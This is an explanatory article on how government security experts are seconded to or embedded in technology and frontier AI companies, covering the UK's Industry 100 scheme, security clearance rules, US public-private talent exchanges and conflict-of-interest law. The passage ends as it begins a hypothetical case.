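# Secondment and embedding of government security experts in technology companies

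## What secondment and embedding mean, and why AI companies are candidates

Governments and technology companies sometimes place security staff inside each other's organisations. A company's malware analyst may spend a day a week at a national cyber agency, an intelligence officer may work for a year in a company's security team, and a regulator may keep an inspector permanently on a firm's premises. The practice has drawn new attention since 2026 because of US directives and proposals that would have government specialists and outside evaluators work more closely with frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

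Secondment is the temporary loan of an employee to another organisation while the original employment continues. The lending organisation is called the home employer, and the receiving organisation is the host. US agencies often call this arrangement a detail. Because the original employment continues, a secondee usually takes daily tasks from the host but depends on the home employer for pay, promotion and the next posting.

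Embedding is a broader term than secondment. It means placing a person to work inside another organisation, with regular access to its premises, staff or systems, whether or not the person is formally seconded. A bank inspector with a permanent desk in the bank, for example, is embedded but not seconded. A security liaison is an official who carries threat information and requests for help between an agency and a company. Many liaisons do this by telephone from their own offices, and they count as embedded only if they have regular access to the company. Outside advice, one-off assessments and career moves are neither secondment nor embedding. AI companies have hired former intelligence officers, for example, but those people no longer work for their old employer.

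### Four arrangements

Placements differ in direction (who goes where) and in purpose (whether the person is there to help or to check).

A company can lend staff to an agency. Under Industry 100, for instance, British companies lend specialists part-time to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The agency gains people who know how commercial systems work, and the specialists learn some of what the government knows about attackers. The obvious worry is that they will take this knowledge back to their employers, which could give those companies an advantage over competitors with no staff at the NCSC.

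An agency can lend an official to a company. The company gets a colleague who understands how hostile intelligence services operate and knows whom to call in government, and the official learns how the technology is made. Both sides take a risk, because the official may tell the agency more than the company meant to share, or may grow fond of the company and start thinking about a job there.

An official can also work in a company to supervise it. A resident examiner or inspector is a regulator's employee who works permanently on the supervised firm's premises. The firm does not set the examiner's or inspector's tasks and normally cannot send them away. The constant danger is capture, in which overseers drift towards the interests or outlook of the people they oversee. Years of working alongside those people can encourage it.

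Lastly, an independent organisation can embed an evaluator in an AI company, with access like an employee's, to check its safety practices. The evaluator works for neither the state nor the company. If no law backs the placement, the access lasts only as long as the company consents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is willing to take such evaluators, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock market filing.

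Real schemes do not always stay within one of these four categories, and the line between helping and supervising is the easiest to cross. Suppose a company welcomes an official as an adviser, and the adviser discovers a breach that the company has not reported. The company cannot hide from the official anything the adviser learns, because they are the same person. Engineers who understand this may tell the adviser less, which makes the adviser less useful.

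### Clearance and the need to know

Much of what an agency could tell a company is classified, so how much it can share depends largely on whether the people involved have security clearance. A clearance is a government decision, made after background checks, that a person may see classified information.

People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. In Britain a registered sponsor must start the process. United Kingdom Security Vetting, the main government provider of clearances, sends back any application without a valid sponsor, according to its guidance for sponsors, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. A prospective sponsor in government goes through the department's security authority. One in a company goes through its site security controller, but this route is open only to contractors with a Facility Security Clearance, the state's approval for a firm to handle classified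 work. The sponsor identifies who needs a clearance and at what level, and can also ask to share or transfer an existing one, according to the official guide *How to use the NSVS Portal as a Sponsor*. A secondee who already holds a clearance can therefore avoid a second round of vetting. In the United States, similarly, a company cannot put itself forward for clearance and needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it.

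The two British clearance levels that matter most here are Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV), both described in the government's guidance *National security vetting*, last updated in September 2024. SC is for posts with long-term, frequent and uncontrolled access to SECRET material, and it also allows occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET. Vetting staff check criminal records, including spent convictions, credit history and the records of the Security Service (MI5). They interview the applicant only in exceptional cases. DV is for frequent and uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET, or for any access to TOP SECRET codeword material, which the state restricts to a named group. It adds a full review of the person's finances, a detailed interview with a trained investigator, and interviews with referees. A department must formally review a DV clearance after seven years and an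 SC clearance after ten, or after seven for contractors without a Facility Security Clearance.

The Baseline Personnel Security Standard sits below both and covers identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions. It is not a formal clearance, and a careful private employer could do roughly the same checks unaided.

American clearances are named after the classification levels of the information they cover. Under Executive Order 13526 (2009), information is Secret if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "serious damage" to national security, and Top Secret if the damage would be "exceptionally grave". A Secret clearance makes the holder eligible for information up to Secret, and a Top Secret clearance for information up to Top Secret. SC roughly corresponds to Secret and DV to Top Secret. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can hold full clearances,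 which is awkward for AI companies that recruit researchers from all over the world.

A clearance makes its holder eligible to see classified information but does not give access to any particular file. The holder must also have a need to know, meaning that whoever controls the information has decided that this person requires it for an official task. Executive Order 13526 requires this in addition to the clearance, along with a signed non-disclosure agreement, and British policy follows the same principle. An analyst with DV who works on ransomware has no need to know about submarines. Similarly, a cleared official working at an AI company does not gain a right to everything the agency holds on that company, and a cleared company employee on loan to an agency sees only what the agency chooses to show.

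These rules explain why a company usually cannot receive a classified warning unless some of its own staff hold clearances. If an agency intercepts a message in which a foreign service discusses recruiting someone at a company, for example, a warning would reveal that the agency reads that channel, so officials classify it. They can then brief a cleared employee, or remove everything that points to the source and release the rest. Removing those details takes time and may leave the warning too vague to act on. Executive Order 13526 also lets an agency head disclose classified information to uncleared people in an emergency, when an imminent threat to life or the defence of the homeland requires it, but a warning about a suspicious job applicant is unlikely to qualify.

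Giving one person at the company a security clearance only partly solves the problem of sharing classified warnings. A security chief who hears a warning is not allowed to repeat it to an uncleared chief executive, or to the uncleared engineer who would have to change the system. Much of a liaison's or secondee's value comes from turning classified information into instructions that uncleared people can follow.

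### Why frontier AI companies

The argument for giving AI companies this sort of help starts with model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power and a large skilled staff, but the result is a set of files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model on suitable hardware and, with some further training, weaken its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. A thief can also eavesdrop to learn company secrets that are not in any file, such as which training methods worked.

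Officials and security firms commonly believe that states want this material, though some of them have a stake in that view. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), FBI director Kash Patel called protecting it one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Counterintelligence is work to detect and frustrate spying, including by people whom a rival has recruited or planted inside an organisation. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Strider, a firm that sells intelligence about such threats, as saying that spies target the big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

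A federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had taken thousands of pages of confidential AI information for the benefit of China (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). The verdict is better evidence than opinion that an insider at a leading AI developer has stolen secrets to benefit a foreign state. The incident that set off most of the discussion in late 2026 is much less clear.

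On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. The Department of Justice says meetings there often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with government. OpenAI concluded that one of its own engineers, a Saudi national, Abdulrahman Alfozan, had planted the recorder. According to Newsday's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company put a camera in the room, and the FBI says it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. Agents arrested him on 9 October.

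Alfozan is charged with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Prosecutors alleged contact with the Saudi royal family, according to the headline of CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. They also said that the Saudi government had paid for one-way tickets home for his wife and son, and that a Saudi military official booked another flight when the first fell through. The defence replied that the official is the wife's brother-in-law, 凤凰网 reported.

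None of this amounts to a charge of spying. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had earlier kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, granted release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Tse said "There is no spy story" for now, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Tse had also been uneasy about the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to cover the whole bail, and compared the offer to a blank cheque, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

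It is also unclear what information was taken. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have since alleged that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). If true, more was taken than overheard conversation, but this would not mean that the files included model weights.

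Anthropic has described a different way for attackers to get in, through its staff. In the filing before its stock market listing in November 2026, the company wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue, according to Constantin. It also warned that state-backed actors or competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Companies tend to list every danger in such passages, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, but here Anthropic was telling a securities regulator about something that had already happened.

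These incidents partly support bringing in the state. OpenAI found the device, traced it and filmed the suspect with its own cameras, but it could not arrest anyone, and prosecutors put messages and travel bookings before a court. An applicant with a false identity is a harder problem for a private employer, which has no access to Security Service records or their American equivalents. But clearances are for posts that need them, so a company cannot have all its engineers vetted just to learn more about them. Companies can also carry out some of the remedy without officials. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers concluded from the OpenAI case that AI companies need tighter control over what their own employees can access.

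All of these threats come from people who have a legitimate reason to be in the building or are trying to get one. Secondees, inspectors and embedded evaluators also have such a reason, so they could pose the same threats.

### Five questions to ask of any placement

Titles are a poor guide to what a placed person really does. Five questions get closer.

1. Who pays and directs the person? The two can come apart, as they usually do in a secondment. It helps to know as well who writes the annual appraisal and who can end the placement early.

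2. What may the person see? There are two sets of secrets, and two gatekeepers. The state decides on classified information, through clearance and need to know. The company decides on its code, weights, incident records and board papers, unless a law takes that decision away from it. An official with DV and no login to the company's systems may be a good source of warnings and a poor judge of whether anyone has acted on them.

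3. Whom must the person tell, and whom may the person tell? A duty to report a breach is very different from permission to mention it. The same goes in the other direction, when a company's specialist at an agency learns of a flaw in a product that the home employer uses, or that a rival sells.

4. What happens if the company refuses? If the official goes home and nothing else follows, the arrangement is help. If a fine or the loss of a licence follows, it is supervision. In between lie the cases where refusal is lawful but costs the company its threat briefings or its government contracts, and where "voluntary" needs some care.

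5. What result does anyone measure? The number of secondees, meetings or reports is easy to count and says little about security. Better measures would be flaws that the company fixed because of the placement, or the time between a warning and a repair. Counterintelligence is especially hard to score: a year without a known theft may mean that the defences worked, that nobody tried, or that somebody succeeded and the company has not noticed.

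## Industry 100: company specialists on part-time loan to the UK's cyber agency

Industry 100, or i100, is the NCSC's main scheme for borrowing specialists from British companies. Secondees spend between one day a month and one day a week at the agency, and their employer keeps paying their salary. About 160 people were taking part in October 2025.

### From a target of 100 to a community of 160

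The scheme began in October 2016, according to the payments news site The Paypers, which drew on Reuters reporting. The NCSC planned to have 100 private-sector staff, paid for by industry, working inside the agency by the end of the 2017/18 financial year. Philip Hammond, then chancellor, launched the scheme publicly in February 2017. That August, the public-sector technology news site UKAuthority reported that Hammond wanted the secondees to test and challenge the government's thinking on cyber security, and expected them to take useful experience back to their employers.

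Recruitment was slow at first. In late August 2017 the NCSC was still advertising for people to investigate the security of internet-connected devices, work on web applications and study the move from dedicated telecoms equipment to software. In its 2018 annual review, the NCSC counted 132 professionals from 60 organisations since the programme began, from sectors including law, aerospace, nuclear power, and oil and gas. The review covers the period to the end of August 2018, five months after the deadline, and the count includes everyone who had ever joined, so it does not show whether 100 people ever took part at the same time.

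Another 72 secondees, from more than 56 organisations, worked at the agency over the following twelve months, according to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2019* (2019). That brought the total for the first three years to just over 200. In October 2025 the NCSC reported that 43 people had joined during the year and that the community had reached "an all time high of 160". The 160 must be current participants, because the total had passed that number six years earlier.

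Fewer people joined the scheme in 2024–25 than in 2018–19, but more were there at once, so they probably stay longer. If 43 people joined every year, a community of 160 would imply an average stay of nearly four years. In 2019 the NCSC still described the placements as short-term.

The scheme was still running in autumn 2026. The NCSC (2026) listed it among its industry programmes on the website that carries its annual review for the year to August 2026.

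### A placement from application to return

An applicant sends the NCSC an expression of interest form and a CV. Agency staff then look for a team that could use the person's skills. If they find one, the applicant and the team talk informally about possible work. If both sides agree on a placement, the NCSC starts bringing the person in. Individuals can make the first approach, but their employer has to release them and keep paying them, so in practice it has a veto.

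Every i100 secondee needs SC clearance, a fairly heavy requirement for someone who may work only one day a month. Having only SC also limits the work a secondee can do, because much of what a signals intelligence agency collects is likely to be TOP SECRET codeword material, which is open only to people with DV. A secondee with SC alone can help write a warning, or design the system that sends it out, without seeing the intercepted messages behind it.

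Placements range from one day a week to one day a month. This makes i100 an unusual secondment, because secondees return to their employer after each day at the NCSC rather than at the end of the placement. Someone who spends Tuesday at the NCSC is back at the company on Wednesday, so the company benefits from new knowledge straight away, and sensitive knowledge has no time to go stale.

### What secondees have worked on

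The NCSC describes the results of i100 in general terms, usually with one line per project, and does not name the secondees or their employers. The best publicly documented project is Share and Defend, through which the agency tells internet providers and similar firms about malicious websites and other threats so that they can block them for their customers. The NCSC credits secondees with "pivotal contributions" to its development, particularly on threat intelligence data and the sharing of indicators.

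An indicator of compromise is a technical trace of an attacker, such as an internet address the attacker often uses or the signature of a piece of malware. The NCSC had been trying for years to share these indicators with companies. By 2018 it was running a pilot with one of the country's leading internet providers, whose customers got the extra protection automatically and for free. But many of the indicators were stored on top secret computers, and an official had to check each one against a strict set of policies before release. The NCSC admitted in 2019 that this took so long that information could be irrelevant by the time it got out.

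Its remedy was the IOC Machine, a system at GCHQ's headquarters in Cheltenham that carries out the policy checks in seconds. An analyst then reviews the findings and decides whether to release the indicator. The number of indicators sent to internet providers and other industry partners rose tenfold, to more than 1,000 in an average month.

Faster release only helps if the companies receiving the data can use it. An internet provider has to load the data into its own filters, and it will want to know how often the list includes legitimate sites by mistake, since customers complain when those are blocked. People who run such filters understand this better than intelligence officers do, so Share and Defend is a natural place for a secondee. However, the NCSC does not say what the secondees built or changed, so outsiders cannot distinguish their work from that of the permanent staff.

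Secondees have also done technical research into cyber risks to aviation, including satellite navigation. Navigation signals are weak by the time they reach an aircraft, so an attacker can jam them or broadcast false ones. The NCSC presents this research as a highlight of the year to October 2025 but does not describe the findings or say whether an airline or manufacturer changed anything as a result.

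Earlier placements were more varied. In 2018–19 secondees worked in threat operations, capability development and the teams that deal with outside organisations. Some built systems to detect adversaries in real time, while others launched products to alert their own sectors to new threats or spent time with students on CyberFirst, the NCSC's programme for young people who might go into cyber security.

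Energy has since overtaken finance as the critical national infrastructure sector with the most i100 members. The NCSC has also brought in more specialists in artificial intelligence, biometric authentication and post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers). The NCSC does not say whether any of the AI specialists come from frontier AI companies.

### How much work 160 part-timers can do

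Because the 160 secondees work part-time, they supply the equivalent of only about 9 to 33 full-time posts, at roughly 220 working days a year per post. If they all came one day a month, the NCSC would get 1,920 days of work a year (160 × 12). If they all came one day a week, over about 46 working weeks, it would get 7,360 (160 × 46). The true number must be between these extremes, since some secondees come weekly and others monthly, but it will be a little lower than that mix suggests because members join and leave during the year and miss some of their days.

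Those posts would be expensive to fill through ordinary recruitment. The technology news site Tech Monitor reported that the Treasury was criticised for advertising for a head of cyber security at £50,550 to £57,500, when the average private-sector salary for such a role was £93,112, according to the recruitment site Glassdoor. At that private-sector rate, industry contributes between about £0.8 million and £3.1 million a year in salaries to i100. This estimate is rough because secondees vary in seniority and the salary figure is several years old.

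Days are an imperfect measure of what the agency gains. Someone who comes in once a month can criticise a draft or explain how a power company runs its control systems, but will struggle to build software, because much of each visit goes on catching up. On the other hand, 20 full-time recruits could not bring first-hand knowledge of dozens of different companies. The sum does show that i100 cannot be a large part of the NCSC's workforce. Any value it has comes from what these people know and whom they can ring when they return to their companies.

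### What the 80% rating measures

The main published evidence that i100 works is a survey of the NCSC hosts who receive the help. They rated over 80% of secondees as "valuable", "highly valuable" or "indispensable" to the agency's missions, and impact was highest in the work on national resilience. The survey is limited evidence, but it is encouraging because hosts see the work up close and would notice a secondee who never turned up or had nothing to add.

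Hosts are also likely to rate secondees generously, because they asked for a specialist, met the person beforehand and paid nothing for the help. Even so, up to 20% of secondees were not rated "valuable", which would be about 30 people if hosts rated the whole community. The rating may also work against one of the scheme's original aims. Hammond wanted secondees to challenge official thinking, but hosts may give lower ratings to people who criticise their projects.

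The survey measures how satisfied hosts are, and they could be satisfied even if the number of successful attacks had not fallen. A better test would not be hard to design. For Share and Defend, the NCSC could record how long providers take to block a website after an analyst confirms it is malicious, and compare the months before and after a provider's specialist joined the team. For the aviation research, it could count the weaknesses that manufacturers repaired. The October 2025 update reports no such results. It also doesn't report what employers think, although the NCSC was already collecting feedback from early participants in 2017 and planned to publish it.

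### Why employers keep paying

Companies continue to pay their secondees "to maintain independence", according to the NCSC. It does not say whose independence it means, but most likely it is the secondee's independence from the agency. People who do not rely on the NCSC for their salary can tell it that its advice is unworkable and risk only their part-time placement. The arrangement also had a financial attraction. The plan in 2016 was for industry to fund the scheme, and a finance department is more likely to approve specialists it does not have to pay.

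The objection is that secondees who do not depend on the NCSC still depend on their employers. For example, a bank's analyst might help draft national guidance that would oblige banks to replace costly equipment. Even without pressure from the bank, the analyst might favour its interests because it conducts their annual appraisal.

That description of the danger is fair, but changing who pays would do little to reduce it. In most British government secondments, the host department refunds the salary, but the secondee stays on the employer's payroll and terms and returns there afterwards. To end that relationship, the specialist would have to resign and take a government job, and would then no longer be a secondee or have current knowledge of the company. The danger is therefore a reason to monitor what secondees work on rather than to have the NCSC pay their salaries.

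The complaint about fairness between companies is stronger. On the salary figure above, a secondee who comes in one day a week costs the employer about £19,500 a year, and one who comes in monthly costs about £5,100, before pension contributions and lost fees. A large bank will hardly notice the expense, but for a five-person security consultancy, one day a week from one employee is 4% of its total staff time. If only large firms can afford a place, the NCSC will hear mostly about their problems, and they will get most of the contacts and the early understanding of where policy is heading.

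It is hard to tell how often this happens, because the NCSC publishes the sectors its secondees come from but not the size of their employers. The early figures do not suggest that a few companies supplied most of the secondees. The 132 people who had joined by August 2018 came from 60 organisations, an average of 2.2 each, and the 72 who joined over the next year came from more than 56, an average of less than 1.3 each.

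The NCSC has also created a less time-consuming way to take part. NCSC's *Cyber League* (2024) describes a group, open to people who cannot spare the time for i100, whose members join workshops and discussions with the agency's threat analysts. This only partly addresses the complaint, because an organisation must have a prominent role in UK cyber security or threat intelligence and sell security products or services to British customers. Those rules exclude a small manufacturer or water company that only needs protection. ITPro's *Inside the NCSC's plan to create a national threat tracking A-Team* adds that members must pass security checks and have lived in the UK for the last five years, and that most were likely to come through i100 anyway.

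### The civil service alternative

The Digital Secondments Programme, launched in 2024, brings technical architects, data engineers and similar specialists into other parts of the British government, such as the Home Office and the tax authority, HMRC. Secondees keep their existing salary and benefits and, unlike Industry 100, the programme offers to reimburse their employers, according to Civil Service Careers' *Digital Secondments Programme*. An employer may agree to forgo some or all of this money, for instance when the secondment is very short.

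These placements are also much longer. The first contract lasts up to twelve months and can be extended by another twelve. The work is normally full-time, though part-time arrangements can be discussed. The posts are senior, at deputy director level or the grade below, with salary bands from £57,000 to £128,900. One full-time secondee gives a department about 220 days a year, as much as 18 i100 members who come in monthly or nearly five who come in weekly. It would be unreasonable to expect an employer to pay for that much time out of goodwill, which explains part of the difference between the two pay rules.

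A host that reimburses a secondee's salary costs must also pay VAT on them, because the tax rules treat it as the buyer of a service, according to the Cabinet Office's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2024). For the NCSC, reimbursement would also create a conflict of interest, which the present rule avoids by keeping money out of the relationship. The agency checks whether security companies meet its standards, and in 2019 more than 180 organisations were partners in that assurance work. If it also paid some of those companies for staff, it would be judging its own suppliers, and consultancies would have a reason to treat secondments as a line of business.

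As a compromise, the NCSC could keep the rule for large companies and reimburse small ones. Paying for 20 secondees from small firms, at one day a week each, would cost around £390,000 a year on the same salary figure. This would solve most of the fairness problem and leave the agency with few paid arrangements to monitor.

### Confidentiality and commercial advantage

A secondee might learn at the NCSC that a listed company has suffered a breach it has not yet announced, and the employer could profit from that information. The NCSC's general description of i100 covers pay and clearance but not what a secondee may tell the employer or how the agency handles conflicts of interest. The civil service brochure is much more specific. Its rules are for a different programme, and the NCSC may apply others, but they show how Whitehall approaches the same problem.

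Under those rules, secondees must not disclose confidential information from the placement, during or after it, and nobody should ask them to. The ban on asking is sensible because it also covers managers at the secondee's own employer. The Official Secrets Act, the Civil Service Code and the employer's own standards also apply. Applicants have to declare shareholdings, business interests, close personal relationships and anything else that could affect their judgement, and must report new interests as they arise. The department records how it handled each one. The brochure also states that insider dealing is a crime, which matters to anyone who hears about a breach before it is announced.

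After a secondment, the government's Business Appointment Rules can restrict a person's work for up to two years to stop officials from profiting from inside knowledge. But a secondee who returns to their previous job does not normally have to apply under the rules, because the department and the employer should have agreed at the start how to handle the risks and written this into the secondment agreement.

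Most of this would work badly for i100. The brochure lists overlap between the home role and the secondment role as a possible conflict of interest, but the NCSC usually invites people because of that overlap. An energy company's specialist is useful on energy resilience because both jobs deal with the same subject. Restrictions on later employment make little sense for someone who returns to the company every week. That leaves the choice of projects as the strongest safeguard. A host can keep a firewall maker's engineer away from reports on rival firewalls, but those reports then lack input from the person who understands the products best.

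A duty of silence can protect documents and names, but secondees will still remember what they learned about how officials think. Rob Anderson, later research director for the public sector at the analysis firm GlobalData, was seconded from the computer company IBM to the Cabinet Office team that managed commercial relationships. The government was then trying to rely less on single large suppliers, and the Cabinet Office reimbursed IBM for Anderson's salary. Anderson told Tech Monitor that knowing the private sector had helped officials negotiate better deals and save public money, and that experience of both sides now helps in writing about them. This is Anderson's own account, and it contains no hint of misconduct. But it shows why the conflict is so hard to remove, because the secondment that gave the government useful knowledge of its suppliers also gave Anderson knowledge of the government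 as a customer.

Companies can also influence the agency. Those that supply specialists have a say in projects and advice that affect their own markets, an advantage over companies that don't take part. This is closer to lobbying than to spying, and it need not be sinister, since industry input can help the agency write guidance that companies are able to follow. Publishing the names of participating employers alongside the projects their specialists worked on would let outsiders judge this influence.

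Secondees under i100 help the agency with its work and do not supervise or inspect their employers. By contrast, the cleared staff of the Huawei evaluation centre examined their own company's equipment on the state's behalf. A company that declines to lend anyone faces no penalty under the scheme, though it gives up some contacts and perhaps a little goodwill.

### No published scheme for lending NCSC staff to companies

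Everything the NCSC has published about i100 concerns people coming into the agency. Police secondments have gone the same way. In 2018 the coordinator and the engagement lead of a network of regional cyber crime officers were both on loan to the NCSC. There seems to be no public scheme for placing NCSC or GCHQ staff in companies, and so no published terms on who would pay them, what they could see or whom they would report to. Such placements may still exist, because an intelligence agency has good reasons not to advertise where its officers work, and it could arrange a single loan privately with a company.

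Elsewhere in government, outward secondments happen but are not the main route. UK Government Security's *Cyber security secondments* advertises no outward placements, and tells civil servants who want one to talk to their line manager, their department's personnel team and the organisation they would like to join. The Digital Secondments brochure mentions an ambition to offer places outside the civil service "in due course". When the science department set up a separate scheme, the Expert Exchange, under Michelle Donelan, its officials were also exploring whether they could send civil servants into universities and companies.

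Some trainee officials already go on secondment to companies. *A digital fast stream secondments journey* (2026), a post on the blog of the government's former Central Digital and Data Office, is one trainee's account of six months in a commercial organisation. The trainee learned a lot about managing products and dealing with stakeholders, and recommends the experience especially to colleagues who have seldom worked outside government. That secondment was meant to train the official. An experienced threat analyst on loan to a technology company would go mainly to help the company, and would know a good deal that its staff are not cleared to hear.

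## US talent exchanges: officials on loan to companies and technologists on loan to government

The United States has published laws for lending officials to companies, and Britain seems to have no such laws. The US armed services have placed officers in industry for decades, and since 2016 Congress has let the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) exchange civilian staff with companies. The government places few people in companies, and most of those placements are educational. Bringing people in from AI companies has been harder, because they earn far more than the government pays and often own shares in their employers.

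### Officials sent to companies

The Air Force and Space Force run Education with Industry, which places their people in companies for about ten months. The program had 80 participants in the 2025 fiscal year (51 officers, 16 civilians and 13 enlisted members), according to *Enabling the DAF's Warfighting Acquisition Workforce* (Rios, 2026), a set of slides by the official who manages acquisition careers in the Department of the Air Force. The department plans to take 5–10% more people in 2026–27 and to open a track for lieutenant colonels, colonels and equivalent civilians in 2028. The Army's Training with Industry is similar and usually lasts a year. Both programs have placed people at technology companies such as Amazon. Participants are still paid by their service and owe it further service when they return.

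Civilian officials go to companies under the Public-Private Talent Exchange, which is governed by section 1599g of title 10 of the US Code. PolicyRisk's *§1599g Public-private Talent Exchange* reprints the full statute. A placement lasts between three months and two years and can be renewed up to a total of four years. The official, the company and the department sign a written agreement, and either the department or the company can end the placement at any time for any reason. Before an official leaves, the department must certify that the absence will not harm its mission.

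Officials on loan to companies must hold a permanent post at grade GS-12 or above, roughly the level of an experienced professional, and be experts in their field, according to the Department of Defense's *Information Paper* (2025). They stay on the department's payroll during the placement. When they return, they must work for the government for twice as long as they were away. Anyone who breaks the agreement without good reason owes the government all the expenses of the placement.

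The return duty is meant to stop companies from using placements to recruit. It may work well enough when the host pays modest salaries, but a company that pays its engineers half a million dollars a year could use a signing bonus to cover the debt an official owes for breaking it. *Trading Places* (2021), a review by the non-profit Partnership for Public Service and the consultancy EY, reports that managers of several exchanges said they knew officials might leave for their hosts, but none could recall it happening.

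Many of the first hosts already sold to the department. The pilot year's twenty participants included Boeing, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon, Deloitte and Booz Allen, according to Booz Allen's press release *Taking Public-Private Partnership to the Next Level*. The law now requires at least 20% of each year's placements to involve small businesses. The Army has used the scheme to send procurement staff to companies for six months to learn digital engineering, as the U.S. Army's *A Digital Dive* describes.

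A smaller exchange covers cyber and information technology staff. In 2021 it could have no more than 50 Defense Department employees away at once, and they owed service only for as long as they had been away, according to the Partnership for Public Service. Both the host and the home supervisor appraise the participant, and the exchange will merge into the main one when its own legal authority expires, according to the Department of War's *Cyber Workforce Rotation Programs*.

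The intelligence agencies have an equivalent law, section 3334 of title 50. It also allows loans in both directions and keeps visiting company staff on their employer's payroll. According to PolicyRisk, the agencies can do two things that the Defense Department cannot. They can reimburse small businesses, and an agency head can ask a visitor in writing to do inherently governmental work, which normally only officials may do, such as awarding a contract. The Defense Department could make the same request until Congress removed the option in 2021. By then the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had drawn up a checklist of possible conflicts of interest and formed a working group from its 18 agencies, which designed a pilot.

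### Evidence of results

Participants tend to like these schemes, but there is little evidence about what the schemes achieve. The slides by Rios report consistent praise for Education with Industry, and list better negotiation and faster programmes among the benefits of investing in staff, but give no figures for either. The department could test the negotiation claim by comparing the prices that returning officials negotiate with those negotiated by similar colleagues who stayed. Those colleagues would need to be equally promising, because the services pick promising people for these placements.

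The Partnership for Public Service relied on interviews and a discussion with programme managers, who had an interest in their programmes' success. It found that some agencies evaluated placements formally and others just asked participants how things had gone. In one of its clearest results, a Walt Disney executive on loan to Customs and Border Protection advised it on airport queues, and the agency put up clearer signs, videos and countdown clocks. A civilian Navy employee who was on loan to a consulting firm when the pandemic began learned there how to manage people remotely, and returned ready to run a remote team.

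These are useful things to learn, but they have little to do with protecting a company from spies. An official who is there to learn also needs time to become useful. The Navy employee, Meghan Chu, said that the host expected people to build networks and find their own work, which was hard to do in six months. An experienced counterintelligence officer would have more to offer on the first day but would also need time, because warnings do little good until colleagues trust the person giving them.

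Education with Industry, with 80 people, is also too small to make up for the experience the Air Force and Space Force have lost. Rios reports that about 3,600 of their acquisition staff left through a resignation scheme in 2025, with an average of 13 years' experience each.

### The conflict-of-interest rules

Anyone who works for both government and a company could use one job to benefit the other. American law deals with this risk partly through criminal statutes, most of them in title 18 of the US Code.

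Section 208 bans officials from acting on matters that affect their own finances. It applies in three steps:

1. Is the official taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter, such as a contract, an investigation or a rule for a specific industry? Giving advice counts, even if somebody else decides.
2. Would the matter affect the finances of the official, a spouse or a minor child? The interests of an organisation that employs the official, or with which the official is negotiating for a job, also count.
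3. If so, the official must stay out of the matter, which lawyers call recusal, or remove the conflict, for instance by selling the shares. An agency can also grant a written waiver in advance, and some small holdings are exempt.

For someone on loan from a frontier AI company, the ban covers much more than that company's own contracts. A testing requirement that applied only to frontier developers would affect the employer's finances even if it did not name any company. The person would normally need an exemption or a waiver to advise on it, though the government may want advice on exactly this subject.

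Section 209 bans officials from taking outside pay for their government work, out of concern that whoever pays them will also influence them. Without exceptions, this would make secondment from companies impossible. The ban therefore does not cover people who serve without government pay, or special government employees, who are expected to work no more than 130 days in a year. Section 1599g also explicitly provides that visiting staff keep their company salary, as Industry 100 secondees do. The Office of Government Ethics has warned that this creates a risk of "divided loyalties", according to the Partnership for Public Service.

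Because the exchange does not require visitors to be paid only by the government, it relies on restricting what they do and see. They count as Defense Department employees under section 208 and several other ethics laws, and they may not do inherently governmental work. They also may not see trade secrets or other non-public information that would be commercially valuable to their home company. A visitor from one AI company could therefore help the department secure its networks but could not read a rival's confidential security report. A separate criminal law, section 1905, punishes officials who disclose confidential business information they learned through their work.

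The last set of rules applies after people leave government. Section 207 permanently bans former officials from representing anyone else to the government on a specific contract or dispute in which they took part personally and substantially. A two-year ban covers matters they were responsible for in their final year, and senior officials must wait at least a year before lobbying their old agency. These waiting periods are called cooling-off periods.

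In December 2025 Congress removed section 207 from the rules for company staff in the Defense Department exchange. The Department of War's *PPTE Fact Sheet* (2026) welcomes the change and gives the example of a contractor's engineer who spends a year at the department. It says that under the old rules the engineer could not communicate with the same office for one to two years after returning to the company, a risk that deterred many top experts, and that the engineer can now communicate with it immediately.

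There is a good case for removing the shorter bans, because a company will hesitate to lend an engineer who cannot then speak to one of its main customers. But the amendment also removed the permanent ban on visitors representing their company over a contract they had worked on during their visit, a change the fact sheet omits. Section 208 should keep visitors away from contracts their employers are likely to seek, so the loss of the permanent ban matters mainly when a company enters a competition later. Congress could have removed the shorter bans and kept the permanent one with very little burden on companies.

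### A year inside a company that bids for the official's agency

Suppose that a civilian network engineer in an Army office is to spend 2027 at a company that bids for that office's contracts.

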